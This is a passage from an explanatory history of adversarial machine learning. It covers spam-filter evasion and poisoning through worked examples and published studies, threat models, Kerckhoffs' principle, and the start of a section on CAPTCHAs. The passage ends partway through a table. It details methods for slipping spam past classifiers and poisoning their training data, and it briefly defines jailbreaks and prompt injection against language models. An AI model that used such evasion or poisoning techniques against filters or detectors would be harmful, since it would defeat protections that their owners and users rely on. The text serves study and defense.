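# The history of adversarial machine learning, from spam filters to language models

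## What an attack on a learning system is

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on learning systems and of defenses against them. A learning system is a program that learns its rule from examples instead of getting it from a programmer. Spam filters, virus scanners, face recognition and chatbots all work this way, at least in part, and for each of them, some people would profit if it failed. The two basic kinds of attack are evasion, which means changing an input so that an already trained system misjudges it, and poisoning, which means changing or adding training data so that the system learns a faulty rule.

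Most of the early history concerns classifiers, programs that assign an input to a class, such as spam or legitimate. To build one, an engineer collects examples that people have labeled, describes each by a list of features (for an email, the words it contains), and runs a procedure that searches for a rule to separate the classes. One of the simplest procedures, naive Bayes, counts how often each feature appears in each class and treats the features as independent pieces of evidence.

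The engineer then tries the rule on labeled examples held back from training. A filter that gets 99 in 100 of those right should do about as well next week if next week's mail resembles the test mail. More exactly, past and future examples must be independent draws from the same probability distribution. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which describes a software library for testing such systems, adds the assumption that the training data are trustworthy. The usual guarantee does not cover inputs unlike anything in the training set. An attacker can look for regions with few training examples, because a training procedure can assign those regions to either class with almost no increase in measured error, as Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns*, their survey of the field.

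Data also change without any attacker. Vocabulary shifts and companies launch products, so engineers retrain their filters on recent mail to keep up with what they call drift. An attacker's changes are different because they respond to the filter. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, the first paper to treat spam filtering as a game between filter and spammer, observed that methods for handling drift do not allow the change to be "a function of the classifier itself". Office slang changes regardless of which filter a company uses, but spammers drop the word "free" because the filter penalizes it. After the filter is retrained, they have new words to avoid.

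This is also why a good test score is weak evidence that a system can withstand attack. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, imagine a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure. An attacker who searches for a failure needs to find only one, and can then reuse that input for as long as it works.

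### A filter with four words

Suppose a filter has trained on 100 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones, and that only four words matter to it.

| Word | Spam messages with the word | Legitimate messages with the word | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 40 | 5 | 8 | +3 |
| free | 40 | 10 | 4 | +2 |
| thanks | 10 | 40 | 1/4 | −2 |
| meeting | 5 | 40 | 1/8 | −3 |

Each weight is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. Independent pieces of evidence multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the filter can simply add up the weights of the words it finds:

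score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

Here each w is a weight, and each x is 1 if the message contains the word and 0 if it does not. The score is linear. A score of zero means even odds that the message is spam, and each additional point doubles the odds. (A full naive Bayes filter also counts absent words as evidence, which this simplified example ignores.) The owner sets a threshold of 1, so the filter blocks any message whose odds of being spam are better than two to one.

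"Claim your free prize" scores 5 and "Are you free on Friday?" scores 2, and the filter blocks both. The second is a false positive, an innocent input that the classifier flags. A spam message that gets through is a false negative. Raising the threshold to 2.5 would let the question about Friday through, but it would also let through every spam message whose only suspicious word is "free". The right threshold depends on how much each kind of error harms the owner.

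The spammer now edits the prize message, with the threshold back at 1. Adding "meeting" lowers the score from 5 to 2, which is still too high. Adding "thanks" lowers it to 0, and "Claim your free prize. Thanks for the meeting" reaches the inbox. Misspelling "prize" as "pr1ze" also works, because the new spelling wasn't in the filter's training data and so has no weight. Biggio and Roli describe both tricks as standard practice among spammers. In early research on such attacks, the attacker changed the words with the largest weights first, to limit the number of edits and keep the message readable. The attack doesn't change the filter or its accuracy on everyone else's mail.

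Targeting the largest weights is the simplest case of a general method. The gradient of a score lists its rate of change with respect to each input, and together these rates give the direction in which a small change to the input raises the score fastest. An attacker who wants a lower score moves the opposite way. For a linear score, the gradient is the list of weights, here (3, 2, −2, −3), and it is the same for every message. A spammer can only include or omit a word, but a pixel's brightness can change very slightly. If each input can change by at most some small amount ε, a linear score can fall by as much as ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so many tiny changes can add up to a large drop in the score.

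In many classifiers, the gradient of the score differs from point to point, so the attacker takes a small step, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. This method requires a score that varies smoothly. Decision trees, which sort inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions, do not have smooth scores, but an attacker can train a smooth model to imitate the tree and follow that model's gradient.

Poisoning changes the counts in the table. Suppose the filter retrains every week on the mail it received, and the spammer starts putting "meeting" and "thanks" into most of the spam, without caring whether any of it gets through. In the next training set, 80 of the 100 spam messages contain each word. The legitimate counts stay at 40, so both ratios become 2 and both weights become +1. A colleague's "Thanks for the meeting", which used to score −5, now scores 2, and the filter blocks it. Every label in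 that training set is correct, and the spammer caused the error only by choosing which words to put in the spam.

Poisoning can also help later spam get past the filter. If the attacker gets enough "prize" messages into the legitimate pile that 40 of its 100 messages contain the word, the weight of "prize" falls from 3 to 0. The original prize message then scores 2, and adding a single "thanks" is enough for it to pass.

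The toy example makes poisoning look like more work than it is, because the spammer had to write most of the week's spam. In the Berkeley dissertation *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) reported that an attacker could make a real filter, SpamBayes, unusable by controlling as little as 1 percent of the training messages. Nelson's broader point was that an attacker can exploit a learning system's ability to adapt, which is the main reason for using such a system.

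### Threat models

A claim that a system is secure has to specify the attacker. A threat model is a statement of what that attacker wants, knows and can change. For example, a spammer who may rewrite a message without limit can always get past the filter by sending a note about a meeting, but this would not count as a break because the note no longer sells anything. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute.

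Some attackers are satisfied with any mistake the system makes, while others need a particular one. The maker of a malicious program, for example, wants a scanner to classify it as harmless and has little use for a scanner that flags harmless programs as malicious.

Researchers working on images usually limit the attacker with a perturbation budget, written ε, which requires the altered input x′ to lie within distance ε of the original x. Under one common way of measuring distance, no pixel may change by more than ε. The idea is that a change so small cannot alter what the picture shows, so any change in the classifier's answer must be a mistake. An input altered to produce such a mistake is an adversarial example, though the term also covers larger changes. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers do not keep to such budgets, but they defend the budgets as well-defined and think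 a system that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. That seems right, but passing the small-change test is little evidence that a system can withstand an attacker with more freedom. In malware detection, the size of the change hardly matters as long as the program still does its damage.

A budget makes it possible to define robustness as a number. For each example, take the largest error that any permitted change can cause, then average over the examples:

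average over (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(f(x′), y) over all x′ within ε of x ]

In this formula, f is the classifier, y is the correct answer and L is a measure of error. Ordinary accuracy is easy to estimate from a few hundred samples, but researchers usually cannot compute the maximum inside the brackets exactly. They approximate it by attacking the system as hard as they can, so a weak attack makes the system look more robust than it is.

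Attacks are also classified by how much the attacker knows. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and internal design. A white-box spammer, for example, would have the table of weights above. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge, but may be able to send the system inputs and see its outputs. A black-box spammer could open an account behind the same filter, mail it a few dozen variants of a message and see which arrive. Gray-box attacks fall between the two.

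A black-box attacker still knows something about the target. Biggio and Roli note that anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels, and can guess from its purpose what sort of pictures it was trained on. This is often enough for the attacker to gather similar data, train a substitute model, design an attack using full knowledge of the substitute, and try it on the real target. Researchers call it transfer when an attack built on one model succeeds against another.

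Researchers have long disagreed about which kind of attacker a defender should plan for. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek objected that it was unrealistic to assume an attacker had perfect knowledge of the classifier, and worked out how an attacker could learn enough by sending queries. Twenty years later, *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) similarly argues that black-box attacks are the real threat to network intrusion detectors, because intruders have no access to the internals of a deployed detector. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), by contrast, defends white-box testing, arguing that it permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defense.

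The two camps are largely answering different questions. One is how many intruders will get in next month, which requires studying what real intruders know and can do. The other is whether a defense works at all, which should be tested white-box, because a system that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands an ignorant one, but the reverse does not hold.

### Why the design should not have to stay secret

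The preference for white-box testing comes from a rule in nineteenth-century military cryptography. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, set out six requirements for an army's cipher. The second was that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. He meant the secrecy of the code books, tables and machines, not of the key. If many officers carried this equipment, the enemy could capture it in any engagement, so armies that depended on its secrecy had to restrict ciphers to a few commanders.

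The encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) states the principle's modern form, that a cipher's security should rest on the choice of key alone and the designer should treat everything else as public. The mathematician Claude Shannon put it as "the enemy knows the system". Designers can follow the rule without publishing anything, as long as they plan as if the enemy had already read the design.

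The principle does not specify what counts as the key in a learning system. Carlini and colleagues propose two conditions for a legitimate secret: the defender can easily replace it if it leaks, and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers meet both conditions if the defender draws new ones for each input. A fixed set of random numbers added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover the numbers by subtracting the expected output from the actual one. A trained model's weights make a poor key by this standard, because replacing them requires retraining and the model's outputs leak information about them.

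How much an attacker should be assumed to know is partly a matter of judgment. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner say that a convincing threat model should at least give the attacker the model's architecture, its training algorithm and the ability to send queries, though it can keep the weights secret.

The comparison with ciphers is limited because cryptographers can often prove that a system is secure under stated conditions, whereas Vassilev and colleagues note that no comparable proofs exist for widely used learning algorithms. For most defenses in this field, the evidence of security is that nobody has broken them yet.

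### Later systems and some dates

A neural network is a model built from layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. Training uses the gradient of the error to adjust the weights. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It generates text by making these predictions one after another.

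The first theoretical papers on evasion appeared in 2004 and 2005, and both were about spam filters. Biggio and Roli complain that many later authors date the field from 2014. Researchers poisoned a system that generates signatures for computer worms in 2006 and a spam filter in 2008. In 2013 two groups independently used gradients to fool neural networks, and one of them coined the term "adversarial example". From 2022 researchers turned much of their attention to language models. The new attacks were jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give output it was trained to refuse, and prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against the wishes of its user or operator. By March 2025 the NIST taxonomy covered both alongside evasion and poisoning.

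## Spam filters and the first theory of evasion, 1998 to 2008

Many junk-mail filters sold in 1998 relied on rules that users wrote by hand, such as discarding any message containing "FREE!". In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) objected that users had to keep revising these rules as junk mail changed, and that the rules gave no measure of confidence. They trained a naive Bayes classifier on mail that people had already sorted. Besides words, it used about 35 phrases and 20 other clues, such as the hour of arrival (most junk came at night) and the sender's domain (almost none came from .edu addresses). Because losing a legitimate message is much worse than seeing an advertisement, the filter blocked a message only if its estimated probability of being junk was above 99.9 percent.

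Sahami and colleagues also tested the filter on one user's mail for a week, after training it on 2,593 messages from the year before. It caught 36 of the 45 junk messages and misfiled 3 of the 177 legitimate ones. One of the three was spam that someone had forwarded with a comment, and the other two were news items of little importance to the user. They concluded that the method was practical for commercial use. The test was small, however, and the spammers had no reason to try to evade an experimental filter on one person's mail.

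Naive Bayes filters became popular after the programmer Paul Graham published an essay about his own. (Graham told USENIX, the computing association, that he had not invented the idea, only a variant that worked well and was easy to implement.) Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, started from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and computed for each word the probability p that a message containing it was spam. He counted every appearance in legitimate mail twice, to make false positives rarer, and kept each p between 0.01 and 0.99. For a new message, the filter took the fifteen words whose probabilities lay farthest from 0.5 and combined them:

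P = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / [ p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅) ]

The logarithm of the odds, P/(1 − P), is a sum of word weights, as in the four-word filter:

log [P/(1 − P)] = log [p₁/(1 − p₁)] + … + log [p₁₅/(1 − p₁₅)]

In Graham's mail, a message containing "sex" had a 0.97 probability of being spam, or odds of about 32 to 1, and one containing "sexy" had a probability of 0.99, or 99 to 1. A message with both words and no other evidence therefore has odds of about 3,200 to 1. Words like "tonight" and "apparently", which seldom occur in spam, lower the odds. On his own mail, Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate ones.

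Graham was fairly optimistic that the filter would work even if spammers knew exactly how it worked. He expected a misspelling to soon become stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling, because only spammers use it. He thought adding innocent words would help only if they were words from the recipient's own mail. Graham got a lot of mail about the programming language Lisp and no spam that mentioned it, so "Lisp" was almost a password to his inbox, but it would not help a spammer writing to anyone else. He also thought a message bland enough to pass would not sell much. He printed one spam message that had got through because it happened to contain "perl", "python" and other words from his working life, which he put down to chance. Within two years, researchers were looking for ways to get spam through filters by deliberately adding such words.

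### Misspellings, hidden words and pictures

John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the free naive Bayes filter POPFile, read a great deal of spam to improve the filter. *The Spammer's Compendium* (Graham-Cumming, 2003) lists eleven tricks, most of which exploited a difference between what a person sees and what a program reads. Spammers wrote "M O R T G A G E" with spaces and "V1DE0" with digits. They also put an invisible HTML comment in the middle of "millionaire", or cut a message into vertical strips and reassembled it on screen as a table.

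Image spam puts the sales pitch inside a picture, which leaves a word-counting filter with almost nothing to count. One of Graham-Cumming's examples consisted of two pictures and a link, with no text. To handle such messages, POPFile treated the domain names in the message's code as words, which helps once the filter has seen other spam with the same domains.

Wittel and Wu pointed out in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004) that most of the material these disguises produce occurs only in spam, so a filter that parses it correctly gains a new clue. POPFile stripped out the comments and rejoined the spaced letters.

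Adding innocent words attacks the sum more directly. Spammers hid them in white text on a white background, or put a news story about weapons inspections in Iraq inside a fake HTML tag that mail programs would not display. Anthony Baxter, a developer of the free filter SpamBayes, said in a news story reposted by the mailing list Information Security News that at least half the spam he looked at now contained a paragraph or two of random text. Until recently, he had seen it in one or two messages a week.

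### Ten thousand messages to one inbox

Random text was a poor way to attack a personal filter. Graham had argued in December 2002 that spammers needed words especially innocent for each recipient, such as the names of friends, and had no way to find them. Graham-Cumming tested random words on his own filter, POPFile, and presented the results at the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004. He later recalled in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) that when he added random words to a short spam message, POPFile let through only 0.04 percent of the variants.

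Graham-Cumming then gave the imaginary spammer feedback. Each message carried a web bug, an image that the recipient's mail program fetches from the sender's server, so the sender learns that the message has arrived. Whenever a variant got through, he trained a second Bayesian filter on its added words. A BBC story quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) called this the "evil" filter. After 10,000 messages, he had a small set of words that could get spam past POPFile.

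Graham-Cumming considered the attack impractical because it took 10,000 messages to reach one person and failed if the mail program did not load remote images. But he soon reported an easier way to find words. In *spam classification breaker*, a discussion on a Python mailing list, Graham-Cumming (2004) said he had looked at the uncommon words near his email address on the web and that about 40 percent were "pure ham" (ham is slang for legitimate mail).

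The words that worked on his filter included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", which would be useless against most other people's filters. Another participant in *spam classification breaker* gave this as one reason why personal filters are hard to beat. The same participant had occasionally seen spammers attach their pitch to a copy of something the target had posted publicly. The copied text supplies the right words, but doing this for millions of people takes a lot of work.

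A filter that a whole company shares is a better target than a personal one, since one list of good words works on every inbox behind it. Wittel and Wu trained two free filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, on public collections of mail. They then made 1,000 variants of a short spam message, each with 100 common English words added. SpamBayes classified 943 of them as legitimate and labeled the other 57 unsure, while CRM114 caught all 1,000. Critics objected that the test messages had very little header information, on which most Bayesian filters rely heavily. Even so, the experiment suggests that results from one filter may not hold for another.

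### Filtering as a game

None of this work told a filter's owner how to respond to a spammer who chooses words well. Dalvi and colleagues gave a formal answer, which begins with what each side wants. In their experiments, the owner gains 1 for each correct decision, loses 1 for each spam message that gets through, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message blocked. The spammer gains 20 for each spam message that gets through and pays 1 for each word added. (The theory also charges the owner for measuring features, but in email this costs almost nothing.)

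The owner's utilities determine the threshold. Blocking a message is worthwhile when the odds that it is spam exceed

[U(legitimate, passed) − U(legitimate, blocked)] / [U(spam, blocked) − U(spam, passed)]

With a loss of 10 for a blocked legitimate message, this is (1 + 10)/(1 + 1), or odds of 5.5 to 1. With a loss of 1,000, the odds are about 500 to 1.

The gap of a message is the amount by which its log-odds exceed the logarithm of this threshold. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that closes the gap. For each possible change i, let cᵢ be its cost and gᵢ the amount by which it lowers the log-odds, and let dᵢ be 1 if the spammer makes the change and 0 otherwise. The spammer's problem is to

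minimize c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ

subject to g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + gₙdₙ ≥ gap

with at most one change to any feature. This is an integer program, an optimization problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Dalvi and colleagues call the solution the minimum cost camouflage. The spammer uses it if it costs less than a delivered message is worth, and otherwise sends the original.

Suppose a message scores 4.0 above the threshold and the spammer can add good words that each lower the score by 0.8. Five words lower it by exactly 4.0, which is enough because the filter blocks only messages strictly above the threshold. Each word costs the spammer 1 and delivery is worth 20, so adding five words yields a net gain of 15. A message 17 above the threshold would need 22 words, which would cost more than delivery is worth.

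If all words cost the same, the spammer can add the best ones first. With unequal costs, starting with whatever lowers the score most per unit of cost can fail. Suppose the spammer could also add a phrase worth 3.1 at a cost of 3.5. It lowers the score more per unit of cost than the single words do, but it leaves a gap of 0.9, which takes two more words to close and brings the total cost to 5.5. Five single words would cost only 5. The general problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method for every case. Dalvi and colleagues handled this by rounding the log-odds to whole steps and building up the solution from smaller gaps. Even in their slowest test, finding the camouflage took about half a second per message.

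The owner's counter-move is to consider where an innocent-looking message might have come from. A spammer may have written it that way, or may have started with something worse and disguised it. The ordinary filter uses the probability that a spammer writes a given message x′. The new filter uses the probability that a spammer sends it:

P(sends x′) = sum of P(writes x) over every spam message x that the spammer would turn into x′

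The sum includes x′ itself only if the spammer would leave it unaltered.

Suppose each of the five good words in the example occurs in 2 percent of spam and a little over 4 percent of legitimate mail. The same spam with none of these words is then 49⁵, or about 280 million, times as common as spam that contains all five by chance (98 percent divided by 2 percent is 49). The spammer would add the words to every copy, turning it into this exact message. Once the owner counts those copies, the camouflaged message is far above the threshold again.

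Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. These are the results with the loss for blocking a legitimate message set at 10:

| Spammer's move | Naive Bayes: spam missed | Naive Bayes: legitimate blocked | Adversary-aware: spam missed | Adversary-aware: legitimate blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
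| None | 94 | 2 | not reported | not reported |
| Add words | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Add words, paying by the letter | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

Adding at most 20 words got every spam message past the ordinary filter, while the adversary-aware filter did about as well as if there had been no attack. The second result depends on very strong assumptions. Each side must know all of the other's costs and utilities, and the spammer must know every weight in the original filter, so that the owner can calculate exactly which words the spammer will add. The spammer must also not suspect that the owner is doing this. The owner also needs clean training data, and later attacks on SpamBayes showed that this is risky to assume. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that complete knowledge was unlikely in practice, but thought each side could make a rough guess about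 the other.

A rough guess about the spammer's behavior may not be good enough. A perfectly rational spammer never sends a blatant message that a few added words could disguise, so the formula assigns such a message zero probability of being spam, and the filter passes it. Dalvi and colleagues noted a benefit of this, that legitimate messages that happen to look like spam now get through. But a lazy spammer who added no words would get through too.

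They wanted to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing only its own. They proved that one exists in a special case, but computing one is generally intractable, and they left the question open for later game models. Instead they simulated repeated rounds on Ling-Spam. In each round, the spammer fitted a naive Bayes model to the filter's latest decisions and added the words that looked most innocent. Those words then became common in spam, so they stopped looking innocent in the next model and the spammer dropped them. Once they had disappeared from spam, they looked innocent again and the spammer went back to them. As a result, the filter's utility kept alternating between two values.

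### How many words a spammer needs

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek replaced the all-knowing spammer with one who has to guess or experiment. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label. One was naive Bayes, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up weights but chooses them jointly to separate spam from legitimate mail. With both filters set to block 10 percent of legitimate mail (a rate that labeling errors inflated), the maximum entropy filter missed 31 percent less spam than naive Bayes.

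A passive attacker gets no feedback from the filter. Adding random dictionary words backfired, because so many spammers were already doing it that a random English word had become, on average, evidence of spam. Words frequent in news articles or conversation helped, but the attacker usually needed about a thousand or more. Words far more common in ordinary English than in a public archive of spam worked much better. With the right collection of English text, 112 such words got half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes, and 149 got half past the maximum entropy filter.

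An active attacker can send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. The attacker starts with one legitimate message and one spam message, and changes the first toward the second a word at a time until the filter blocks it, which produces a message that is only barely spam. The attacker then adds dictionary words to this message one by one, and any word that gets it past the filter is a good word. A longer version of the procedure compares good words with spammy ones to find the good words with the largest weights.

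| Attack | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: test messages | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Active, first good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Active, best good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Half of the blocked spam got past either filter with 150 words or fewer in the passive attack, and with 30 or fewer in the best active one. The more accurate filter was also easier to beat with test messages, since it put larger weights on individual words. When Lowd and Meek forced those weights to be smaller, attackers needed 60 to 100 percent more words, but the filter was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes. Sending 60,000 test messages is reasonable if it gets 10 million messages delivered, but far too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

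In their theoretical paper of the same year, Lowd and Meek defined the attacker's task and named it adversarial classifier reverse engineering. The attacker has one message that the filter blocks, one that it passes, and a cost function that measures how far any message is from the ideal sales pitch. The attacker can submit any message and see whether the filter blocks it. The goal is to find a passing message whose distance from the ideal is the smallest possible, or within a fixed factor of the smallest. The number of queries may grow only polynomially with the number of features and the sizes of the classifier and the two starting messages. The attacker does not have to reconstruct the whole filter.

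Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can evade a linear classifier with continuous features at a cost as close to the minimum as desired. The attacker finds a point near the boundary, then moves each feature in turn until the decision flips. A feature with a large weight needs only a small move, so the distances give the relative weights. The minimum-cost evasion changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, since changing any other feature would cost more for the same drop in the classifier's score.

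Words are harder, because a message either contains a word or doesn't. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete. But if all changes count equally, the attacker can still find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts with the list of changes that would turn the ideal spam into the known legitimate message, then deletes any change that isn't needed to pass the filter and replaces two changes with one wherever the message still passes. If a list less than half as long also worked when this process stopped, its best change would lower the spam score at least as much as the two weakest changes in the current list combined, so the attacker could have made another replacement.

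Against the Hotmail filters, this method typically found messages within 17 percent of the minimum cost, and the worst were 50 percent above it. With a 23,000-word dictionary, the median attack on naive Bayes took 261,000 queries. Trying only the 1,000 most common words reduced the median to 25,000. In 16 percent of the naive Bayes runs and 28 percent of the maximum entropy runs, the attacker never found a starting point by changing words in the body of the message. The theorems also assume that the filter stays the same during the queries, and Lowd and Meek asked whether knowing how to defeat a classifier one day would still help the next.

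### Retraining and split messages

Frequent retraining was the only defense that Lowd and Meek found effective. In their test, the spammer added good words from a list of 1,000 to each message until it passed the filter. This cut the amount of spam blocked by the naive Bayes filter by 63 or 87 percent, depending on the list, and by the maximum entropy filter by more than 99 percent. They then retrained the filters with 5,000 additional messages, in which the spam contained words from the same lists. Both filters again blocked about as much spam as before the attack. The test favored the defense, because the spammer didn't switch to new words after the retraining. Lowd and Meek assumed and hoped that filter owners could retrain faster than spammers could find new lists.

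They found the other defenses less promising. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer could search the web for ordinary paragraphs that contain the same words. The filter could also give some wrong answers on purpose, but the spammer could repeat each test and average the results. Graham-Cumming recommended cutting off feedback by blocking web bugs and withholding non-delivery reports. That stops an outsider, but a spammer with an account behind the same filter can check its inbox to see which messages arrive.

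Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, changed the way the filter combines its evidence. In a single sum, enough good words can always cancel the bad ones. Their filter divides a message into parts, scores each part, and treats the whole message as spam if any part is spam:

P(message is legitimate) = P(part 1 is legitimate) × P(part 2 is legitimate) × …

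In the most successful version, one part contains the words typical of spam, another the words typical of legitimate mail, and a third the neutral words. Any good words a spammer adds go into the second part, so they cannot offset the spam words in the first.

Jorgensen and colleagues tested this on 36,674 messages in order of arrival, training on one batch and testing on the next. They added 500 good words to half of the spam and set each filter so that 90 percent of what it blocked really was spam. The share of spam caught fell only from 96 to 93 percent for the split filter, but from 98 to 50 percent for naive Bayes, so nearly every altered message got past naive Bayes. A filter that ignored innocent words was immune to the attack, but it caught at most 76 percent of spam even without an attack, because innocent words help a filter tell spam from legitimate mail.

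How the filter divides a message strongly affects how much spam it catches. Jorgensen and colleagues tested a simpler version that cut each message in half by position, on the theory that spammers put their good words at the beginning or end. It caught 67 percent of spam when the added words came at the end, and 51 percent when they were scattered through the text. The researchers also tested an attacker who knew the training data and the filter's features, and added every useful good word to every spam message. The best split filter still caught 74 percent of spam, while an ordinary logistic regression filter caught 6 percent, but they considered all of the filters defeated for practical purposes.

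It is less clear how much of this real spammers did. Wittel and Wu expected them to adopt stronger attacks only if the gain exceeded the effort, and Lowd and Meek thought the good word attacks then in use might be cruder than their own. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, reported that spam was getting simpler, though more slowly than he had predicted. Even so, Bayesian filters had lost favor by late 2004, partly because of "real and imagined vulnerabilities", according to Blosser and Josephsen (2004) in *Scalable Centralized Bayesian Spam Mitigation with Bogofilter*.

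Graham-Cumming noticed in 2006 that companies selling other kinds of filter said that adding words to spam worked, while those selling Bayesian filters said it didn't. He thought the published attacks were real, but either impractical or possible to defeat. In *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, Zdziarski (2008) wrote that filter developers had expected learning to spare them a cat-and-mouse game with spammers, but had ended up in one anyway.

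## CAPTCHAs and the machines that solve them, 1997 to 2026

A CAPTCHA is a test that a website gives its visitors to keep programs out. The most familiar kind asks them to type the letters in a distorted picture. Websites used such tests partly because spammers were using programs to open free email accounts by the thousand. CAPTCHAs reverse the roles in spam filtering, where the defender trains a classifier and the attacker writes messages to fool it. With a CAPTCHA, the defender makes the confusing inputs and the attacker trains a classifier to read them.

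*Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005) dates the first such test to 1997, at a laboratory of the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. The test protected the company's search engine, AltaVista, which let anyone submit a web address for its index. Some site owners wrote programs that submitted pages in bulk to make their sites easier to find. AltaVista found that the vast majority of automated submissions were for low-quality pages, according to the trade publication Search Engine Watch.

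The inventors described their remedy in a patent, *Method for selectively restricting access to computer systems*. The server picks about eight random characters, stretches and rotates them, lays them over a confusing background such as a maze, and gives the visitor five minutes to type them. The inventors wanted to reduce the abuse to a small, manageable amount and did not expect to end it, since people could still submit bad pages by hand.

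### Security from an unsolved problem

AltaVista's test worked well, but its designers had aimed only to defeat the text-reading software then on sale. In *CAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003) sought a stronger basis for security. Cryptographers assume that nobody can factor very large numbers quickly, then prove that breaking a cipher would require doing so. Von Ahn and colleagues proposed the same approach, with unsolved problems in artificial intelligence in place of factoring.

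In their definition, a test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if it meets two conditions:

- At least a fraction α of people pass it with probability greater than β.
- Any program that passes it with probability greater than η can be used to solve a hard AI problem.

A problem counts as hard if no current program solves it and experts agree that such a program would be difficult to find. The attacker may know everything about the CAPTCHA except the random numbers used to generate each picture, as Kerckhoffs' principle requires. A test that drew its questions from a secret book would not qualify as a CAPTCHA, because an attacker who obtained the book could pass without any advance in AI.

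The gap between people's and programs' pass rates doesn't have to be large, because a site can repeat the test. Suppose people pass 90 percent of the time and the best program 10 percent. If the site gives four fresh tests and requires at least three correct answers, people get in about 95 percent of the time and the program about 0.4 percent, but every visitor has to solve four puzzles.

Von Ahn and colleagues called the arrangement "a win-win situation" because either the test holds and websites can tell people from programs, or someone breaks it and solves a useful AI problem. They conceded that many AI researchers expected all such problems to be solved eventually. They thought this mattered less for CAPTCHAs than for ciphers, because a cipher may have to protect a message for years and a CAPTCHA only has to hold for the few minutes a visitor takes to answer.

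The second half of the argument is weaker than it sounds. In a distorted-text test, the "AI problem" is reading pictures from one particular generator. A program can solve that problem by exploiting a quirk of the generator, such as letters that are always black, without learning much about reading in general. Several later attacks relied on such quirks.

### Finding the letters

Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik, computer vision researchers at Berkeley, took up the challenge almost at once. In *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (2003), they attacked two tests from von Ahn and Blum's group at Carnegie Mellon. EZ-Gimpy, which Yahoo used, showed one distorted word on a cluttered background. Gimpy showed several overlapping pairs of words, and the user had to type any three of the words. Mori and Malik described each point on a letter's outline by the positions of the other outline points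 around it, then looked for known shapes with similar descriptions.

Their first program found individual letters and assembled them into words from EZ-Gimpy's dictionary of 561. It read 158 of 191 test pictures correctly, or 83 percent. A second program, which matched whole words, read 176 correctly, or 92 percent. On Gimpy, where the overlaps made single letters almost unreadable even to people, the whole-word method passed 33 percent of the time. That figure comes from only 24 pictures, but a much lower one would have been enough to break Gimpy, since a program can easily try thousands of times.

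The success rate a site can allow programs depends on what an attacker gains from each success. Chellapilla and colleagues at Microsoft proposed that people should pass about 90 percent of the time and programs no more than once in 10,000 attempts. EZ-Gimpy failed that standard because a program could guess a word at random from its dictionary, without analyzing the picture, and succeed once in 561 attempts.

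They divided the attacker's task into segmentation, which means finding where each character is, and recognition, which means deciding what it is. If a program separates all the characters correctly with probability s, and then reads each of n characters correctly with probability r, it solves the whole test with probability

s × rⁿ

For each of six tests in use, they wrote a simple segmentation routine and trained a small neural network on 1,600 hand-labeled examples.

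| Test | Characters separated | Each character read | Average length | Test solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
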